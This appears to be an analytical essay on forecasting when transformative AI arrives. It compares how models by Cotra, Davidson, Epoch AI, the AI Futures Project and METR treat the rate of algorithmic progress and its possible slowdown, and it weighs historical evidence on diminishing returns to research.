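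Assuming a single rate of algorithmic progress can understate the chance of early dates. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and physical compute grows 2.8× a year, the wait is about 22 years with algorithmic progress fixed at 1.3× a year. If the forecaster instead gives equal chances to 1.3×, 1.7× and 3×, the waits are about 22, 18 and 13 years, and the chance of a wait under 15 years rises from zero to one in three. Cotra's model did give some probability to early dates, because its compute requirement is a wide distribution. But it left out cases that combine a low requirement with fast algorithmic progress, which matter most for a date like 2030.

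Alexander suggests that using distributions might also have exposed the weakness in the assumption about algorithmic progress. A formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input across its plausible range, could have shown that this assumption had a large effect on the answer. The blogger Nostalgebraist had informally noticed that Cotra's algorithmic forecast came from one paper about image classifiers, but treated this as secondary to the argument about Moore's law.

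Open Philanthropy's later model sampled its inputs 10,000 times, which addresses part of Hobbhahn's complaint. For each input, Davidson drew half the samples between his conservative value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive value. This spreads out the results but keeps the best guess as the median of each input. It can't correct a best guess that is too low, and it excludes values outside the range Davidson considered.

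### Rerunning Davidson's model with measured rates

In February 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model by replacing its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and lowering its compute requirement. Each change alone moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy several years earlier.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
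| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox describes the original settings of Davidson's model as growth of about 2.5× a year in effective compute. Epoch AI's figures were 4× to 5× a year for physical compute and 3× for algorithms, or about 12× together. The model has no direct setting for algorithmic progress, so Crox matched the 3× by raising the growth of research inputs. He kept the estimate that each doubling of research produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so research inputs had to grow 140% a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3), compared with the roughly 20% Davidson had expected.

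Crox got the lower requirement by assuming that the best AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model needs about 6 OOM to go from 1% to 100% of tasks. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation would take about 2×10³² FLOP, nearly 4 OOM less than Davidson's 10³⁶. He considers any starting share from 1% to 10% plausible and says the share is hard to ground in evidence. He also used the 3× rate to convert physical compute into effective compute, so the new requirement also depends on the algorithmic assumption.

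Crox didn't run the model with only the algorithmic rate changed, so the growth rates allow only a rough estimate of how much of the move from 2040 to late 2034 is due to algorithms. If the old total was 2.5× and algorithms supplied 1.3×, physical compute supplied about 1.9×. Going from 1.3× to 3× adds 0.36 OOM a year, and going from 1.9× to 4× adds 0.32. So algorithms account for slightly more than half of the faster growth, which suggests about three of the five to six years. Davidson's estimate of 2 to 5 years for a faster software rate is consistent with this.

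Crox also built scenarios outside the interactive model. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, even with algorithmic progress slowing from 3× to 2.25× a year by the early 2030s. He reports that moderate changes to the rate of algorithmic progress have little effect, and that the results change greatly only if one almost entirely discounts Epoch AI's estimate and returns to a rate near 30% a year. His conservative scenario assumes algorithmic progress of 1.5× a year, much slower growth in compute and a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, and reaches full automation around 2035. Because it changes all three assumptions together, it doesn't isolate the effect of slower algorithmic progress either.

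### Was the algorithmic rate the main error?

In 2026, Alexander concluded from Crox's work that the main error in Cotra's forecast was the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Correcting that one input, he argues in Astral Codex Ten, would have brought her forecast very close to other forecasters' current estimates, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Alexander has effective compute growing 3.6× a year in the old forecasts and 10.7× in Epoch AI's data, while Crox has 2.5× and about 12×. Dividing the old totals by 1.3× for algorithms leaves 2.8× for physical compute in Alexander's version and 1.9× in Crox's, so the two disagree mostly about how much the old forecasts underestimated compute. Growth in these models isn't constant, so any single yearly figure depends on which years it averages, which may explain part of the difference. In Davidson's original settings, for instance,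 the growth of physical compute drops to about 25% a year after roughly 2029, when training runs reach their maximum share of the world's chips.

The disagreement affects the verdict. The table shows how long it would take to close the gap of 12 orders of magnitude (OOM) that Alexander mentions, using each writer's figures and assuming constant rates.

| Rates used | Crox's figures | Alexander's figures |
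|---|---|---|
| Old forecasts | 30 years | 22 years |
| Old compute, measured algorithms | 16 years | 13 years |
| Measured compute, old algorithms | 17 years | 18 years |
| Both measured | 11 years | 12 years |

With Alexander's figures, correcting the assumption about algorithms removes almost all of the error, while correcting the one about compute removes less than half. With Crox's figures, the two corrections remove about the same amount of error, and correcting the algorithms assumption alone still leaves the wait almost five years too long. The calculation behind these waits is simpler than either forecast because it leaves out Cotra's limits and AI's contribution to research in Davidson's model.

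Much of the compute error in Alexander's version arises because neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year. By Alexander's figures, physical compute grew 1.3 times as fast as the old forecasts expected, so longer runs are enough to explain the whole gap.

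The conclusion also depends on Ho and colleagues' 3× figure. Their data run from 2012 to 2023, and most predate Cotra's forecast, so the figure is better evidence that she underestimated the existing trend than of what happened afterwards. Among estimates that cover later years, Mertens and colleagues' 3.5× and the Rosetta Stone paper's 6× would make her error larger.

Lower estimates of algorithmic progress could overturn the conclusion that algorithms were the larger error. That conclusion holds only if the true rate is above about 1.7× a year on Alexander's figures, or about 2.7× on Crox's. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives 2.1×, which is above the first threshold but below the second. Patel and Han's 1.57× for models and data together is below both, though it leaves out post-training. Byrnes's estimate of about 30% a year matches Cotra's assumption but doesn't show that she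 was right, because it covers only core training algorithms and leaves out better data and post-training.

Cotra chose a slow rate because she expected progress on narrow benchmarks to overstate progress towards TAI, and this reason is easier to defend than the rate itself. The measured rates come from benchmarks of that kind, and if developers improve their scores partly by training on material that resembles the tests, as Millidge describes, some of the measured gain won't carry over to TAI. Her 1.3× is a forecast of progress towards TAI, while 3× is a measurement of progress on benchmarks, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, her adjustment explains the whole difference only if three-quarters of the measured progress, in OOM, is irrelevant to TAI, which is hard to believe given how broadly language models have improved since 2020.

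Alexander also reports that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, but that date also depends on the lower requirement. Epoch AI's numbers alone give late 2034. Alexander thinks Cotra's requirement was about right. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that works on tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes her results. If he is right, the errors were in the growth rates, and the largest was probably in algorithms. If Crox is right that about 2×10³² FLOP would be enough, the requirement put Davidson's forecast off by eight years, more than the errors in compute and algorithms combined.

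## How do forecasting models make the rate slow down?

If the algorithmic rate falls over time, a forecaster has to add up a different number of orders of magnitude for each year, and the timing of the fall matters as much as its size. Two models that reach the same total gain can give different forecasts for 2030 because the rate starts falling immediately in one and barely falls until the limit is close in the other.

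The four main ways to build a slowdown into a forecast are to cap the total gain, shrink the rate on a fixed schedule, make the rate depend on how fast research effort grows, and make it depend on how fast compute grows.

### A ceiling on the total gain

Cotra set a maximum on gains, and Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model also has a ceiling. Epoch AI's model gets its compute requirement from the Direct Approach, which uses the Chinchilla law to estimate how much training compute a language model would need before a human judge could barely tell its writing from an expert's. The judge reads a text about as long as a scientific paper, because an AI that could produce convincing research would probably be transformative. There may be ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so the estimate is close to an upper limit on the requirement. Epoch AI therefore shifted its distribution of requirements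 downwards.

For algorithms, the model starts from the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu measured for image classifiers. It multiplies that rate by a factor for how much faster or slower progress towards TAI might be, and then applies the ceiling. Epoch AI chose both the factor and the ceiling by polling its own staff. The formula for the ceiling is

gain = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

Here v is the gain that a constant rate would have produced by a given year, and l is the ceiling. Both are factors, such as 1,000×, not orders of magnitude. The modeled gain is almost exactly v when v is far below l, and almost exactly l when v is far above it.

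Growth slows abruptly as v nears and passes the ceiling. When v is a tenth of the ceiling, efficiency still grows at 95% of its original rate (in OOM a year). When v equals the ceiling, efficiency grows at 58% of that rate, and when v is ten times the ceiling, growth has practically stopped.

An appendix lists probability distributions for the inputs. At their medians, efficiency grows 0.365 orders of magnitude (OOM), or 2.3×, a year from 2022, and the ceiling is 5.2 OOM, or about 160,000×. The table compares this ceiling with a much lower one, the 10th percentile of the same distribution.

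| Ceiling | Gain by 2030 (OOM) | Gain by 2036 (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92 | 5.11 |
| 5.2 OOM (median) | 2.92 | 4.95 |
| 2.25 OOM (10th percentile) | 2.24 | 2.25 |

The median ceiling has no visible effect in 2030, and growth stays close to its original rate until about 2033. The low ceiling removes about 0.7 OOM by 2030, slightly more than a year of growth in physical compute at 4× a year. At the median growth rate, roughly one ceiling in five is below the 2.92 OOM that algorithms would otherwise gain by 2030. Most of the effect of ceilings on a 2030 forecast therefore comes from a minority of simulations.

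In the model, the probability that effective compute would exceed the requirement for TAI was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median year of 2029. Epoch AI presented these 2023 results as what extrapolating trends would predict, not as its overall view. At the time, it put the cost of the largest training run at $61 million.

The appendix's numbers probably won't reproduce the 57%, because they match older settings of the model. The appendix gives the baseline rate of algorithmic progress an 80% interval of about 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year, which comes from a staff poll that Epoch AI stopped using in July 2023. The main text now gives a baseline of 0.4 OOM. The appendix also has spending on training runs growing 34–91% a year, but Epoch AI raised this to 146–246% in October 2023. With a baseline of 0.4 OOM and the same adjustment for TAI, the low ceiling would also reduce algorithmic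 progress by only about 0.15 OOM by 2030, because slower progress takes longer to reach it.

### A rate that shrinks on a schedule

A forecaster can also assume that the rate halves every n years. If it starts at a₀ OOM a year, then after t years

rate = a₀ × 2^(−t/n)

total gain = (a₀ × n / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/n))

The last bracket approaches 1 as t grows, so the total gain can never exceed a₀ × n / 0.69. If progress starts at 3× a year (0.48 OOM) and the rate halves every three years, the total gain from algorithms approaches about 2.1 OOM, or a factor of about 116.

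Every row of the table starts with algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year. The last column shows how long it takes to close the 6-OOM gap in the worked example if physical compute grows 4× a year.

| Rate halves every | Gain in 4 years (OOM) | Gain in 10 years (OOM) | Largest possible gain (OOM) | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| 6 years | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
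| 12 years | 1.7 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Never | 1.9 | 4.8 | No limit | 5.6 |

Even the fastest decay adds less than two years to this wait, because most of its 2.1 OOM arrives early enough to count toward the gap. For a larger gap of 12 OOM, though, algorithms supply about 2 and hardware has to supply the other 10, so the same decay lengthens the wait from about 11 years to more than 16.

A decaying growth rate and a ceiling give very different forecasts for 2030, even if they allow the same total improvement. If both start today at 3× a year and are limited to 2.1 OOM in total, then after four years the ceiling has reduced progress by about 0.14 OOM relative to constant growth, and the decay has reduced it by about 0.66. After ten years, growth under the ceiling has stopped completely, but the two totals are within 0.2 OOM of each other. A forecaster who believes that algorithms can improve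 only another hundredfold therefore still has to decide whether the slowdown has already begun.

Decay is easy to add to a spreadsheet, but it makes the rate depend only on the date, so doubling or halving the research budget does not change it. The slowdown in Crox's central scenario is mild, equivalent to a rate that halves roughly every fifteen years.

### A rate that depends on research effort

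Economists who study innovation usually treat new ideas as the product of research, which gives the slowdown a cause. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes the standard version, from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if, for instance, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

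If A rises and E doesn't, the growth rate falls. To keep growth steady, effort has to rise fast enough to cancel the increasing difficulty, which happens when β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = r × growth of E, where r = λ/β

with both growth rates in OOM a year. Davidson's figure of 1.25 for the returns to software research plays the same role as r.

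If r is 1.2 and research effort grows 2.5× a year (0.40 OOM), efficiency grows 0.48 OOM a year, which is 3×. If effort grows only 1.3× a year (0.11 OOM), efficiency grows 0.14 OOM, or about 1.4×. In this framework, sustaining 3× a year for a decade therefore requires research effort to grow nearly 10,000-fold. That is a strong assumption for companies already spending billions, unless much of the effort comes from faster chips or from AI systems.

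Efficiency growth falls to its new rate gradually. In the example, suppose effort growth falls from 2.5× to 1.3× today, and β is 1. Efficiency would still be growing at about 1.9× a year after one year, 1.7× after two and 1.5× after four. The total gain over the four years would be about 1.0 OOM, compared with 1.9 if nothing had changed and 0.5 if the rate had fallen to 1.4× at once. With a lower β (and λ lowered to keep r at 1.2), the adjustment takes longer and less growth is lost before 2030, so two forecasters who agree on r can still disagree about 2030.

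In the extreme case, if effort stopped growing today and β were 1, the rate would fall from 3× to about 1.2× a year within four years. Growth would keep slowing towards zero, but the total gain would have no upper limit.

Some models combine this form with a ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses r to assess whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems did their own research, and makes r less favourable as software nears its "effective limits". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, also treats algorithmic efficiency as the result of spending on software research.

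### How the AI Futures Model sets its software term

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the research-effort form in its current forecasting model. The model forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the people writing code at a leading AI company, followed by several more capable systems. In most of its simulations, more than half of the progress comes from software.

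The model calculates the future rate of algorithmic progress instead of fixing it in advance. Software efficiency follows Jones's equation, with research effort defined as the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by how well it chooses them. The number of experiments depends on both coding labour and compute, which the model treats as slight complements. If a company has far more of one than the other, adding more of the abundant one helps less and less. Growth in efficiency therefore slows if labour and compute grow more slowly, or if the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than effort.

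*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says growth in both inputs may slow soon because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. It assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli, one of its forecasters, thinks modelling data separately would probably make the forecast dates a little later.

The group's earlier model, from April 2025, lacked this structure. It implicitly assumed that steady growth in efficiency never gets harder to achieve, so if research became permanently twice as productive, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, a permanent doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. With r at 1.2, growth eventually returns to its previous rate, leaving algorithms about 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

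With median settings, the new model moved the forecast arrival of a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. The group explains the five-year delay as follows.

| Change to the model | Later by about |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research, and smaller speed-ups from early AI coders | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
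| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Other parameter updates | 1 year |

The table combines diminishing returns and the revised speed-ups in one row, so it doesn't show how much of the delay diminishing returns caused alone. But the slower inputs and the need for experiment compute, which both limit research effort, account for about two of the five years of delay.

Later updates have brought the dates forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that it had not updated its projections of compute and staff since December 2025. One forecaster now expects more investment than those projections assume, and the extra investment would delay the slowdown in software progress.

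METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the effect of the inputs easier to see. Its author, Thomas Kwa, reduced the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. His version has efficiency growing 5× a year in January 2026 and multiplies labour and compute together, each raised to a power:

growth rate of S = (labour)^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency and C is compute. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Kwa's labour term also rises as AI takes over research tasks. Compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and 2× in 2030. Its annual growth then declines to 1.25× by 2058, roughly following the AI Futures Model's projection.

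Kwa gives ranges for the exponents, including 0.3 to 1 for β. The formula gives the long-run rate that his inputs could sustain if AI's share of the research stayed fixed. The middle row uses the midpoint of each range, and the other rows change only β.

| β | Inputs before 2029 | Inputs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15× a year | 5.3× a year |
| 0.65 | 3.4× a year | 2.1× a year |
| 1 | 2.2× a year | 1.6× a year |

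At the midpoint, the starting rate of 5× is higher than the inputs can sustain without more help from AI. Slower growth in labour and compute then reduces the sustainable rate by about 40%, measured in orders of magnitude, whatever the value of β. The uncertainty about β is much larger than this reduction.

In the full model, automation adds labour quickly enough to offset most of this slowdown, and the median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Raising β delays that date more than changing most other parameters does, but METR's sensitivity analysis still gives a median of 2034 at a β of 0.9. The date falls after 2036 only when β is high and automation is slow. Diminishing returns affect the forecast much less than they affect the sustainable rates in the table, because so much of the research effort comes from AI.

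### A rate that depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues use the research-effort form but leave out researchers. E in Jones's equation is then experiment compute alone, and algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as E. They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of the company's research compute. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows the growth of effective compute through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress.

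One cited estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. At that ratio, algorithms would improve about 3.7× a year while compute grows 4× a year, 1.9× if compute growth slows to 2×, and 1.5× if it slows to 1.5×.

One argument for a slowdown uses task length, the time a person would need for the tasks AI can complete. Task length and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at roughly constant exponential rates in recent years. If algorithmic efficiency also grows in proportion to compute, each doubling of effective compute must always multiply task length by the same factor. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length.

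Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant-percentage part on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each group, or 95% after an adjustment for models that had too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more compute makes tasks about 2.8 times longer. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

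The same slope gives another estimate of the algorithmic rate. Dividing the growth in task length by the slope gives the growth in effective compute, and subtracting the growth in physical compute leaves about 3.5× a year. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, this one includes gains from post-training. But its 95% interval runs from about 1.9× to 37×, and the slope comes from only two model families.

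The forecast reconstructs OpenAI's past research compute from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, it uses OpenAI's projections, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, the forecast holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

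The slowdown starts so late that it has little effect on tasks agents would reach before 2029. It delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress they require falls in the slow years. Agents reach a 50% success rate on week-long tasks about two years later than the simple trend predicts. For month-long tasks, the delay is four years at a 50% success rate and seven years at 80%.

If the flattening in the test data is real, each further increase in task length takes a larger increase in compute. When Whitfill and colleagues refitted the model with a curve that bends in this way, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Most adjustments to the algorithmic rate produce much smaller changes. This increase comes from the link between effective compute and capability, which a forecast with a fixed compute requirement leaves out.

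A company short of chips can make its algorithmic progress less strictly tied to compute by hiring more researchers or moving compute from training to experiments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind the task-length data, predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will make up for part of the loss.

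Whitfill and colleagues tested how much researchers matter by adding them to the model. They gave labour about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of task length by about 45%, compared with 50% without researchers in the model. They conclude that including researchers changes the result little.

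That is right for task length, but most of the effect comes from the smaller training runs rather than from algorithms. The algorithmic rate alone changes much less once the model includes researchers. With the paper's numbers, if compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year, algorithmic progress slows from about 2.1× to 1.7× a year. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, it falls by 30%, compared with 50% in the version without researchers.

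In the worked example where hardware growth falls to 2× a year, a 30% slowdown in algorithmic progress gives a wait of 9.7 years. This is about halfway between the 8.0 years with no slowdown and the 11.4 years with a proportional slowdown.

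## What evidence is there that the rate will slow?

Direct measurements up to September 2026 don't show language models' training efficiency improving more slowly, so the case for a slowdown draws mostly on the history of other fields and on how companies do research. That evidence makes some slowdown likely over a decade or more.

### How quickly other algorithms improved

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) collected records from logic solvers, game-playing programs, factoring, physics simulation, industrial planning and machine learning. In these fields, better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, algorithms improved by about 1.2× to 1.4× a year, which is close to what Cotra assumed.

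The fields improved at very different rates. Programs competing at Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, improved by 5–15% a year. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, which companies use to plan production and schedules, roughly doubled in speed every year. Progress also tended to last. Chess programs gained around 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, about half of it from hardware. Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades.

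Machine learning looked worse, with steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. But Grace warns that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other measure. For translation software, an extra point of accuracy at 90% may be worth far more to users than one at 30%. A compute-based forecast needs progress measured in orders of magnitude of compute saved, so shrinking gains in benchmark percentages don't show that the relevant rate is falling.

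Grace expected figures like hers to overstate the progress people care about, because researchers make the fastest progress on what is easy to measure and reports tend to pick out fields that have done well. However, none of these fields had nearly as much money as AI has now, so her survey is a reasonable guide to what a modestly funded field achieves over decades but a weak guide to the next five years of language models.

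Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found a much more uneven record. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to assemble 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement whenever a new method reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. After its first algorithm, the average family improved only 1.44 times. Just under half of the families barely improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year.

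Computer scientists improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their mathematical optimum, that the easy improvements had already been made, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods, but they couldn't tell which. The first explanation doesn't apply to AI, because nobody has proved a minimum amount of compute for training a language model to a given level.

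Progress was mostly smooth in the fields Grace studied, but it came in large, rare steps in those Sherry and Thompson studied. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Grace looked at whole programs, which developers improve in many small ways. Sherry and Thompson looked only at exact methods with guaranteed answers and ignored small savings. Training a neural network is more like Grace's cases, although the switch to transformers was a large step.

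If algorithmic progress depends on occasional large steps, it could stall for years by chance, a risk that an average rate doesn't show. Suppose all of a 3× yearly gain came from tenfold improvements that arrive at random, about once every two years. There would then be roughly a one-in-seven chance of no improvement in the next four years, even if nothing about the research had changed. Developers also find many small gains, so the true chance of such a gap is lower.

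### More research for the same gain

A steady rate of progress can require growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined industries, products and firms and found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

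Diminishing returns to research imply a slowdown only if research effort stops rising. Chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. Their number rose 18-fold over about 45 years, which is only 6 to 7% a year. AI companies have been increasing their research budgets many times faster, and they can't keep that up for 45 years.

The finding also depends on counting the right researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' American productivity data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research inputs 5.15%, so each 1% of extra research went with about 0.27% of extra productivity. But the two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that it is hard to separate the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, the 67 years of data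 contain only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity, and they think the same criticism applies to the other industries in the study.

They then estimated r, the long-run ratio of efficiency growth to research growth, in five areas of software. The last column below shows how fast research would have to grow, given each r, for efficiency to keep growing 3× a year.

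| Area | Measured progress | r | Research growth needed for 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 55% a year, 2013–2024 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 3.8× |
| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 2.8× |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 2.1× |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 2.0× |
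| Boolean satisfiability | Doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 1.4× |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Of these areas with a long record, computer vision is the closest to language models. At its value, research effort would need to more than double every year to sustain efficiency growth of 3× a year, an increase of about 2,000-fold over ten years. At the value for satisfiability, it would need to increase only about 22-fold over the same period. The evidence on returns therefore doesn't settle whether research effort could grow enough to sustain 3× a year for a decade.

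Four of the five estimates are less certain than the table suggests. Each relies on a single figure for total progress and a count of people who published papers on the subject, so Erdil and colleagues had to supplement the data with prior assumptions. Only chess has enough data to estimate r directly, and even there the result depends on the method. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing gives 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. Counting authors also leaves out the computers they used. If faster experiments produced some of the gains, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution.

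If research effort stopped growing, the same paper's central estimates of how quickly each area gets harder imply that a 3× rate would fall to between 1.2× and 1.4× within four years. That is the pessimistic extreme, since leading companies are all still adding staff and compute. Help from AI systems would also count as extra effort, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) estimates that this help is still too weak to sustain faster progress without growth in other inputs.

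### Whether researchers can replace compute

If the supply of chips grows more slowly, companies could hire more researchers to design better experiments. How well that would work depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At a value above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute. At 0, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

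Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company minimising its costs will buy more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response shows how well compute and labour substitute for each other.

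When compute is measured directly, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, so the two substitute easily for each other. A second version instead counts near-frontier experiments, which are tests at close to the size of the largest models and take more compute as those models grow. Its estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

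Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The raw-compute version has somewhat better data, but its answer changed when they added training compute to the regression, and it shouldn't have. The other version has a serious data problem. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. As a result, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression, which probably helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation.

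The assumption also means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays constant, because research and training compute always grow together. If extra researchers contributed nothing without more of these experiments, research effort would have been flat from 2014 to 2024, and algorithmic progress should have slowed sharply. Measurements from those years don't show a sharp slowdown. Companies may have learned to draw conclusions from much smaller experiments, which would explain this. Whitfill and Wu's formula allows for that possibility, but their data can't be used to test it.

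The pessimistic version implies that adding researchers wouldn't speed up algorithmic progress. Taken literally, it doesn't imply that a chip shortage would slow it, because the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same if training and research compute both grew at half their present rates. The more direct worry for forecasters is that discovery depends on total experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in the forecast that links the two growth rates. Gains that depend on scale would also shrink if training runs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit compute. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, still leaves a full accounting of compute's roles in research to later work.

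A slowdown in compute growth would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too, though by less, and how much less is unclear from the evidence. OpenAI's projections have compute growth slowing only after about 2028, so the effect would be much larger in the 2030s than before 2030.

### How much efficiency is left

A limit on total efficiency would slow progress no matter how many researchers and chips a company had. The published figures for such a limit, Cotra's and the one from Epoch AI's staff poll, are judgements, not results derived from a theory of the minimum compute training could need.

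By October 2026, enough time has passed to test Cotra's lower limits, but the test counts against them only for someone who already believes in a fast rate. At 3× a year, algorithms have improved about 1,700-fold since the start of 2020, which is past the limits on four of Cotra's six anchors. If those limits were right and benchmark gains count in full towards TAI, progress should have flattened by now. At Patel and Han's slower 1.57× a year, the gain is only about 20-fold, which is below all the limits.

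The poll's median ceiling of 5.2 OOM leaves more room. At 3× a year since 2022, progress has used up about 2.3 OOM, and the remaining 2.9 would last six more years. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, almost nothing would be left by now. If 3× a year continued until the end of 2036, the total would reach about 7 OOM, well above the ceiling. The poll therefore suggests a slowdown in the early 2030s, but not much of one before 2030.

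Some known sources of improvement, such as filtering the same web pages, run out. High-quality text might also become scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions this possibility but cites Ho and colleagues' finding that most progress has let models get more out of a given amount of data, which would ease a shortage. This is only partly reassuring, because their fit can't distinguish better use of data from better data.

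A limit on efficiency gains may apply to one approach rather than the whole field. The chess engine Stockfish had been improving for years through small changes when its developers added a lightweight neural network for judging positions in 2020, and its efficiency jumped. A forecaster who had estimated the ceiling from the earlier record would have set it too low. A ceiling estimated from today's AI methods could be too low for the same reason, although forecasters can't count on a similar jump arriving in time.

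### Has the rate already fallen?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability score and fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the leading models over time. The best fit puts the break between the lines in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year before the break and by 0.689 a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. METR found a similar change in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which may have gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every four during 2024.

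The acceleration falls just short of the factor of 2 that the Rosetta Stone team had set as its threshold for detecting one. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. The team recommends treating a detection as a prompt for further investigation. The agreement with METR's trend supports the finding, though both measures draw on many of the same models.

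A modest change in capability growth implies a large change in the algorithmic rate. If physical compute grew 5× a year throughout, it added about 0.27 to capability each year, using the paper's average value for the effect of compute. The rest of the annual capability growth was about 0.08 before April 2024, equivalent to algorithms improving 1.6× a year, and about 0.42 afterwards, equivalent to 12× a year. Neither algorithmic rate is reliable, because the effect of compute is so uncertain, but the increase appears for each of the three LLaMA families.

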